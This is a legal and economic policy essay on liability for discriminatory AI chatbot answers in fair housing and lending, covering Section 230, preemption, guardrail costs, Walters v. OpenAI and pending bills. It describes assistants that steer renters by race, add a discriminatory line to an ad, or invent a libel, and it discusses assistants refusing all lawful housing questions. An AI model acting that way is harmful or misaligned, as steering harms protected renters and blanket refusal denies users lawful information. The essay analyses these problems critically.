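Section 230 overrides inconsistent state laws under subsection (e)(3), so it usually protects a website that carries a landlord's "no vouchers" ad, even where state law can punish the landlord. But it overrides state law only where its own protection applies, so a state may hold a company responsible for a chatbot's answer if that answer is the company's own information.

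More recently, the White House has threatened state law. The National Association of Realtors' *Executive Order Targets Disparate Impact Liability* notes that Executive Order 14281 asked the attorney general to determine whether federal law overrides certain state laws. Executive Order 14365, signed later, on December 11, 2025, set up a Justice Department task force whose only job is to contest AI laws that states have passed. Under the same order, a state whose AI laws count as "onerous" can't receive certain federal broadband funds. On March 20, 2026, the White House published a framework asking Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

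To support this campaign, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sought comments on July 1 on a proposed policy statement under which federal law would override a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflicted. The FTC enforces a federal ban on deceiving consumers, and according to the December order, Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination might force models to produce false results. This legal theory would be hard to apply to case A. A state that required the assistant to give Black and white renters the same neighborhoods would not be requiring false answers, since every neighborhood on both lists is real.

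EPIC says the FTC has no authority to preempt state law, and EPIC's president, Alan Butler, says the U.S. president has none either. Their argument is strong, because Congress or a valid agency regulation can override state law, but an executive order or policy statement alone cannot. The task force can still make it expensive for a state to defend its law, and Colorado rewrote its act without waiting for a court ruling.

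As of November 29, 2026, none of the main attempts to override state AI laws had become a statute, according to Broadband Breakfast. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a draft that would preempt state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Their later bill, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It would leave generally applicable laws in place, along with rules for deployers and users.

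That wording would protect most of the state claims in the five cases, because fair housing and civil rights laws apply to businesses of every kind. A state law requiring model developers to pay for outside discrimination audits would be at greater risk. In November, Trahan proposed a change that would let states keep laws more protective than the federal bill. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive, though a federal standard is possible.

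## How liability changes spending on guardrails

A guardrail is any measure a company takes to prevent unlawful output. It can change what a chatbot receives, check what the chatbot writes, or test the whole system before release. Guardrails cost money and can make a chatbot less useful, so a company's spending on them depends partly on how much it expects to pay when an answer discriminates.

### Guardrails and what they cost

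For the renter in case A, the simplest guardrail would delete her race from the message before the assistant picks neighborhoods. This is cheap and prevents the assistant from reacting to that word. Larsen quotes Akinwumi's warning to real estate professionals about racial steering that "the more you tell the system, the worse it becomes".

But some personal details matter to the search. A voucher affects which apartments a renter can afford, and a wheelchair user needs a building without steps. To tell helpful adjustments from harmful ones, Lo suggests checking whether mentioning a voucher moves the recommendations toward or away from the apartments that no other listing beats on rent, commute and size. Deleting stated details also leaves indirect clues, such as the address in case D.

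A listings company can instead use ordinary code to remove homes that don't meet the renter's stated needs, and have the model rank only the rest. When Lo's models did both jobs, 1.8% of their picks broke a stated requirement. Filtering with code eliminated those errors but reduced the models' tendency to pass over better apartments by only 11%. Shorter lists helped more. With instructions to minimize rent, GPT-5.6 Luna included the cheapest apartment in 93.7% of its answers when given ten suitable listings, but in only 53.5% when given 80. If steering happens when a model chooses where to search, having code fetch the listings might also prevent steering, but Lo has not tested this.

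Zillow's *Navigating Fair Housing Guardrails in LLMs* (2024) compares three ways of catching problems in text. The first is an instruction telling the model to refuse questions that mention protected groups. It blocked two unlawful searches, but also a search for homes with accessible features. The second is a list of forbidden words. It catches every listed word but ignores context, so a ban on "Indian" would block questions about the city of Indian Wells, California.

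The third was a classifier, a small language model that labels text as compliant or not. Most of the real questions Zillow collected were lawful, so its team created unlawful ones by inserting protected characteristics and discriminatory phrases, and lawyers wrote more. The team labeled answers sentence by sentence because one bad sentence can be hard to spot in a long reply. *FairHome* (2024) describes a dataset for such a classifier, with 75,000 examples in nine protected categories. Zillow released its classifier as free, open-source software in May 2024 (Zillow, 2024). Zillow's *Breaking new ground in generative AI* explains that developers who use it still have to decide what their chatbot does when it flags text.

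Platforms also have to decide how sensitive to make the classifier. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 messages raise a fair housing problem, and the classifier catches 900 of them but also flags 900 harmless messages. A more sensitive setting would catch some of the remaining 100 but also block more lawful questions. Zillow prioritizes catching violations, but acknowledges that false alarms can alienate users who already face barriers.

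A classifier would probably catch "no children" in case E and might catch the remark about a playground in case C. It would probably miss the answer in case A, which only a paired test would expose.

Paired tests are cheap to run. Lo's 9,945 model calls cost $57.01. The most expensive model cost about 4.5 cents per call, and at that price the 2,880 answers that Samad and colleagues collected from each model would cost about $130. Staff time and fixing the problems the tests find cost more, and the company has to repeat the tests whenever the model changes.

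Logs of real conversations show which questions people ask and whether the guardrails work, but they also create privacy risks. A New Jersey bill, A5607, would generally make companies delete chat logs after two years (Giella, 2026, *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard*). ECOA gives borrowers five years to sue, so the evidence could be gone before the borrower in case D files a claim.

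Refusal rules are the least expensive guardrail for the company. It only has to tell the assistant not to answer questions about neighborhoods or loans, but users then go without answers.

### A simple model of spending

Economists often analyze precautions by assuming that a company minimizes its own total cost. Suppose an assistant would cause $40 million of harm a year without guardrails, and every $2 million spent on guardrails cuts the harm in half. Both figures are invented. If the company spends $x$ million dollars, the remaining harm in millions is

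$$H(x)=40\times 2^{-x/2}$$

The company won't pay for all of this harm, because many victims never sue. Let $L$ be the share it expects to pay for. It then chooses the spending that minimizes

$$x+L\times H(x)$$

The company keeps spending as long as another dollar saves it more than a dollar in expected payments. The first dollar prevents about $13.86 of harm, and each later dollar prevents a little less than the one before. The company therefore spends $x=2\log_2(13.86L)$, or zero if that number is negative.

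| Share of harm the company pays for | Spending on guardrails | Harm that remains | Spending plus harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $7.6 million | $2.9 million | $10.5 million |
| 0.25 | $3.6 million | $11.5 million | $15.1 million |
| 0.05 | $0 | $40 million | $40 million |

Each time $L$ halves, guardrail spending falls by $2 million, until it reaches zero at about $L=0.07$. At $L=0.05$, the first dollar spent on guardrails would save the company only 69 cents, so it buys none.

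A share that low is plausible for some of the five cases. If one in five victims sues, half of those win, and the winners recover their full losses, $L$ is 0.1 and the company spends about $0.9 million. The renter in case A is probably less likely than one in five to sue, because she doesn't know that other people got a different list. Punitive damages can make up for lawsuits that victims don't file. If a company pays for only a quarter of the harm, making it pay four times the losses of those who win would bring $L$ back to 1.

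### Immunity, negligence and strict liability

Immunity sets $L$ to zero, so in this model the company spends nothing on guardrails. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes no matter how careful it was, and the table applies directly. Under negligence, it pays only if it took less care than the law requires.

Suppose courts require $7.6 million of care, the amount that minimizes the combined cost of guardrails and harm. Under negligence, a company that spends this much owes no damages. At $L=0.5$, it would therefore spend the full $7.6 million, compared with $5.6 million under strict liability. So negligence can produce more care than strict liability when some victims don't sue.

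Meeting the standard is no longer the cheaper option when $L$ falls below about 0.37. At 0.25, a careless company still spends $3.6 million on guardrails, but its total cost of about $6.5 million is less than the cost of meeting the standard.

A negligence rule also depends on courts choosing the right standard. If courts accept the customary level of spending, and that level is $3 million, each company will spend $3 million and leave about $14 million of harm unprevented.

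Fair housing law has features of both strict liability and negligence. Vicarious liability resembles strict liability in that a landlord can't escape it by choosing its chatbot carefully. A disparate impact claim is closer to negligence, because the company can justify its policy but loses if a less discriminatory one would have worked. Care can also affect the size of an award. In Kolstad v. American Dental Association (1999), an employment case, the Supreme Court held that good-faith efforts to comply with discrimination law can protect an employer from punitive damages for some managers' acts.

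### What the model leaves out

A company immune from liability may still pay for guardrails to protect its reputation. This motive is probably weaker for steering than for an openly racist reply, because a screenshot of a list of neighborhoods doesn't make it obvious that one was left out.

Contracts can move the cost of liability from one company to another. A large landlord might refuse to buy a leasing chatbot until the vendor shows it the results of paired tests. A vendor with more bargaining power might instead make the landlord responsible for every answer. The landlord then has the most reason to prevent discrimination but can't retrain the model.

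Insurance weakens a company's incentive to spend on guardrails if the insurer pays every claim and charges all its customers the same price. It can strengthen the incentive if the insurer charges less to companies that test, but the insurer has to know which tests reduce claims.

Some companies also have too little money to pay in full the damages a court awards. A startup with $2 million in assets can't lose more than that, so if it could cause $40 million of harm, it may behave much as if $L$ were 0.05.

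### How liability can backfire

Liability could make assistants worse if companies stop testing for fear of creating evidence against themselves. But a researcher can run thousands of tests for less than the price of a dinner for two and send companies the results, so they can't count on remaining ignorant. Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era* includes cases where companies ignore repeated warnings among the harder defamation suits still pending against AI developers.

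Congress could also make testing less risky by extending the confidentiality of lenders' self-tests to tests of leasing chatbots and general assistants. Companies would then have less reason to avoid testing, but the change would also keep some useful evidence from plaintiffs.

Because of the case law on "neutral tools", a cautious lawyer might advise a listings company not to add fair housing rules to its ranking, in case a court decides that the company now shapes the results and loses its immunity. The material contribution test is a good answer to this concern, because stopping a ranking from depending on national origin does not help make anything unlawful. The owner of a general assistant has even less reason to avoid such rules, because it probably has little immunity to lose.

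Refusals are a more serious problem. The owner of a general assistant earns little from any one question about neighborhoods, so it may prefer to refuse them all. Renters then lose lawful information about schools, rents and commuting. Strict liability strengthens the incentive to refuse, because the company pays for harmful answers but receives only part of the benefit of good ones. The Supreme Court recognized a similar danger in Smith v. California (1959), when it struck down a law that punished booksellers for obscene books even if they didn't know the contents. A bookseller facing that risk would stock only books he had inspected, and the public would lose access to lawful ones.

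Companies can respond to liability without making their models refuse more often. Lo found no refusals in a task where models ranked real apartments. Testers can count unnecessary refusals and compare them across groups. Listings companies also have a reason to keep answering, because their business is helping people find homes.

The cost of guardrails also tends to favor large companies. In the economic model, halving the harm costs $2 million whether an assistant has a million users or a hundred million. At $L=1$, a company with $4 million in potential harm would spend about $0.9 million and prevent 28% of it, while a company with $40 million in potential harm would prevent 93%. Free tools such as Zillow's classifier narrow this gap by making each halving cheaper, but a small company still has to adapt them to its product and defend its choices in court.

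### Why Section 230(c)(2) offers little help

Section 230 separately protects the removal of material. Subsection (c)(2)(A) covers good-faith action to restrict access to material that a service considers obscene, violent, harassing or "otherwise objectionable". Subsection (c)(2)(B) covers giving others the technical means to restrict such material, which probably includes Zillow's decision to share its classifier. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Disrupting the Narrative* (2022) argues that without Section 230, services would face more legal risk for moderating and would probably do less of it.

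Subsection (c)(2) protects a rental site if a landlord sues it for deleting a "no children" advertisement, but not if a family sues over another advertisement that the site missed. The site needs subsection (c)(1) to defend against the family's suit.

Section 230(c)(2) does not require the removed material to come from another provider. The Ninth Circuit noted in Barnes v. Yahoo (2009) that even a service that helped develop content can use the subsection's protection when it restricts access to that content. A chatbot company could therefore claim the protection for blocking a reply its own model had drafted.

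However, few people are likely to sue over a discriminatory draft they never saw. The renter in case A objects to the answer she received, which the company still has to defend even if it blocked other discriminatory answers. Choosing neighborhoods, rewriting a sentence or retraining a model changes what the company tells her, which is more than restricting access to material.

Subsection (c)(2) could matter if an assistant refused Black users' housing questions more often than white users'. The company might argue that it had restricted objectionable material. The users would reply that unequal refusals are not in good faith, or that a lawful question about apartments is not objectionable.

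### Walters v. OpenAI

One libel case shows how a court can reward a company's efforts to prevent errors. In 2023 Frederick Riehl, a journalist, asked ChatGPT about a gun rights organization's lawsuit. When he pasted in parts of the complaint, ChatGPT summarized them correctly. When he gave it a link instead, it first replied that it couldn't open the document. After he tried repeatedly, it falsely stated that the suit accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI, even though Riehl had established within about 90 minutes that the statement was wrong, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025).

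Judge Tracie Cason of the Superior Court of Gwinnett County, Georgia, ruled for OpenAI on May 19, 2025. She gave three reasons:

1. A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact. OpenAI had warned users about errors, ChatGPT had told Riehl about its limits, and Riehl himself did not believe the accusation.
2. Walters had not shown that OpenAI was negligent. He offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher would have done, while OpenAI's expert testified without contradiction that the company led the industry in reducing such errors.
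3. Walters admitted that he had suffered no damage.

Walters argued that releasing a chatbot known to make mistakes was negligent in itself. Cason replied that this would amount to strict liability, because a developer would have to pay for every error "no matter the care it took" (quoted in Goldman, *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*).

The American Enterprise Institute (AEI, 2025) argues that the decision encourages companies to warn users and reduce errors. The decision does create that incentive, but it doesn't show that OpenAI did this work because it feared lawsuits, since customers also want accurate answers. Goldman calls the case so weak that it offers only limited lessons, and points out that OpenAI, as the largest company in the field, "essentially sets its own industry standard". A negligence standard based on custom risks letting the leading company set the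 standard it is judged by, and smaller companies may struggle to meet it.

Warnings that ChatGPT makes mistakes would help much less in a discrimination case than in a libel case. They can persuade a reader not to believe a false accusation, but they don't make steering lawful. *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (Tedone, 2026) suggests that even in libel cases, warnings may lose force as people rely more on AI for everyday and professional decisions. Work to reduce errors would carry over better to discrimination cases, because it can prevent the unequal answer.

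### What happened after FOSTA

FOSTA, the 2018 law that exposed online services to more liability for sex trafficking and prostitution, is the main test of what companies do when Section 230 protection shrinks. In March 2018, soon after Congress passed the bill, Craigslist closed its whole personal ads section, including the lawful ads, rather than try to build a better filter. It said that keeping the section open would endanger its other services because users might misuse it.

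FOSTA's wider effects are harder to measure because it became law in the same month that federal authorities seized Backpage, the largest platform in the commercial sex market. *Sex Trafficking* (2021), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, found that the market fragmented and that many people who ran platforms in it moved them overseas. OCCRP's *Online Sex Trafficking Market Has Evolved Since 2018, GAO Report Reveals* notes that nobody can attribute these changes to one event rather than the other. Craigslist's decision is clearer evidence because it came before the seizure and Craigslist gave FOSTA as the reason.

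Federal prosecutors had used FOSTA-SESTA's new criminal offense only once by 2021, partly because they already had other laws that worked. Brookings' *The politics of Section 230 reform* cites studies suggesting that the law probably put sex workers at greater risk by closing sites they had used. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation's *Lessons Learned from FOSTA-SESTA* attributes the law's limited results to courts applying it too narrowly to help survivors. Both accounts could be partly right, because a company can close a feature as soon as it fears lawsuits, even if victims later win very few.

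Housing has a smaller example of the same response. In June 2023 Zillow and other large American listing sites removed a ChatGPT-powered plug-in over fears that its answers might violate fair housing law, according to Online Marketplaces' *New Open Source Zillow Tool Identifies Potentially Discriminatory AI* (2024). Zillow published its classifier the following May and returned to ChatGPT in 2025 with more safeguards. Legal risk seems to have led Zillow first to withdraw and then to invest in safeguards, perhaps because a company that sells access to housing had a strong commercial reason to return. The owner of a general assistant might simply avoid the subject.

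### Removing immunity for AI

None of the main proposals to change these incentives had become law by December 5, 2026. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any federal bill it has not passed by then will lapse.

In 2023 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act, which would have removed immunity from claims involving generative AI. Critics said it would harm American innovation, according to American Action Forum's *Section 230 in the Era of Generative AI*, and the bill lapsed when the last Congress ended. Senator Marsha Blackburn's discussion draft, released in March 2026, would go further and repeal all of Section 230 two years after enactment, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate bill could bring sweeping changes to AI liability*.

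In the economic model, either change would raise $L$ only where a company would otherwise have had immunity. The companies that run the assistants in cases A and D probably have little immunity to lose, so either change would mostly save both sides from arguing about authorship. The listings company in case B could lose a real defense. A full repeal would also expose the ordinary rental site that carries the landlord's advertisement in case E to liability. Neither change would give the renter in case A a new right to sue.

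Congress could instead protect AI companies from liability for content that users direct their models to generate. The American Action Forum discusses this option but prefers laws aimed at specific harms while courts settle the broader questions.

### Treating chatbots as products

The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would create a new federal claim. A developer could be liable for designing a system without reasonable care, failing to warn, breaking an express promise, or supplying an unreasonably dangerous product. The bill combines negligence with a form of strict liability. A deployer would normally be liable only if it substantially modified the system or deliberately misused it. The sponsors present the bill as an incentive for safer design in Hawley's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability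 Claims*. The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee, according to PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act*, and does not appear to have advanced.

*Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, a summary by sponsors Durbin and Hawley, describes several provisions that would raise $L$. Individuals, groups of users and state attorneys general could all sue. Companies could not use contracts to waive users' rights or unreasonably limit liability. The four-year deadline to sue would start only when a person discovered, or should have discovered, the harm and its cause, which would help a renter who learns about steering from a later audit.

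The bill also makes the deployer liable in place of a developer that is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, though the deployer can try to recover the money from the developer later. A landlord would then have a reason to check whether its chatbot's supplier could pay a judgment. But the renter in case A would still have to persuade a court that a biased list of neighborhoods makes an assistant defective.

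New Jersey's A5607 comes closer to pure strict liability. Giella reports that the bill could make a chatbot provider liable even if it had taken all reasonable care, and that it covers businesses that distribute chatbots as well as their developers. The bill passed its first Assembly committee on October 19 and by mid-November was awaiting a decision in the Appropriations Committee. It would probably lead companies to spend more on guardrails, but also lead chatbots to refuse more requests. It creates a duty to prevent injury to "a user", so it might help the renter in case A but not the families shut out by the advertisement in case E.

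Other federal efforts have different targets. In October, Wu (2026) reported in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers over harm their AI agents cause. It is unclear whether the draft would cover a list of neighborhoods. Senate leaders have also discussed a duty of care for AI developers. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes it as a duty to prevent catastrophic risks, such as biological or nuclear threats, so it would not directly affect housing advice. The negotiators had published no text by mid-September.

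### Safe harbors for tested systems

A safe harbor protects a company from some or all liability if it meets a standard set in advance. For a housing chatbot, the standard might require paired tests in several cities, a limit on differences between groups, and a new test after each model update. No pending federal bill appears to offer such a safe harbor. The defense for algorithms that HUD dropped in 2020 was similar, and Colorado's abandoned 2024 act would have created a presumption that companies following its rules had taken reasonable care.

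The closest pending proposal is another New Jersey bill, A5090, which has been in committee since May. It would fine generative AI platforms $20,000 for each failure to prevent certain harmful conduct, including offenses involving children, but give them a defense if they made reasonable efforts. It isn't a fair housing bill, and a "reasonable efforts" standard would leave companies less certain of what they have to do than a specific test would.

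A safe harbor's effect depends on $L$. Suppose it requires $5 million of guardrails and removes all liability. At $L=0.25$, a company without the safe harbor would spend $3.6 million on guardrails and expect to pay $2.9 million in damages. That totals $6.5 million, so it would choose the safe harbor, and harm would fall from $11.5 million to $7.1 million. At $L=1$, the company would cut its guardrail spending from $7.6 million to $5 million, and harm would rise. At $L=0.05$, it expects to pay $2 million in damages, so it would reject any safe harbor that cost more.

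A safe harbor is therefore most useful where victims rarely sue, as in case A, provided it isn't too expensive. Its tests would have to require useful answers and give common questions more weight, to avoid the weaknesses of Meta's ad-delivery targets. Full protection would leave the remaining victims without compensation. Congress could limit that loss by protecting tested systems only from punitive damages.

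### Limits on liability for users' misuse

The White House framework of March 2026 recommends that states not hold AI developers liable for "third parties' unlawful use of their models", but Congress has not enacted the recommendation. Tran (2026) warns in *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* that the boundary between developer and third-party responsibility is unclear for generative AI because the company's design and the user's prompts both shape the output.

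Such a rule could bring the developer's share of liability for state claims in case E close to zero. The landlord used the assistant to write an unlawful advertisement, so the developer would argue that he was the wrongdoer. A family could answer that the developer designed an assistant that accepted an openly discriminatory request and added another discriminatory line. If the developer won that argument, it would have little financial reason to install even a cheap filter for "no children".

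The rule should not apply in case A, because the user did nothing unlawful. In case C, the developer might try to invoke it by blaming the landlord or the vendor, even though neither told the chatbot to discourage families. That would be a strange use of a rule about misuse, but the wording doesn't clearly prevent it.

Tran expects states to respond with narrow design requirements, which a company could less easily describe as liability for someone else's conduct. A law requiring paired tests before release might be one such requirement. But under the same framework, states should not regulate AI development, so a developer could challenge the testing law on that ground instead. States would face less legal risk if they required landlords and lenders to test the chatbots they use.
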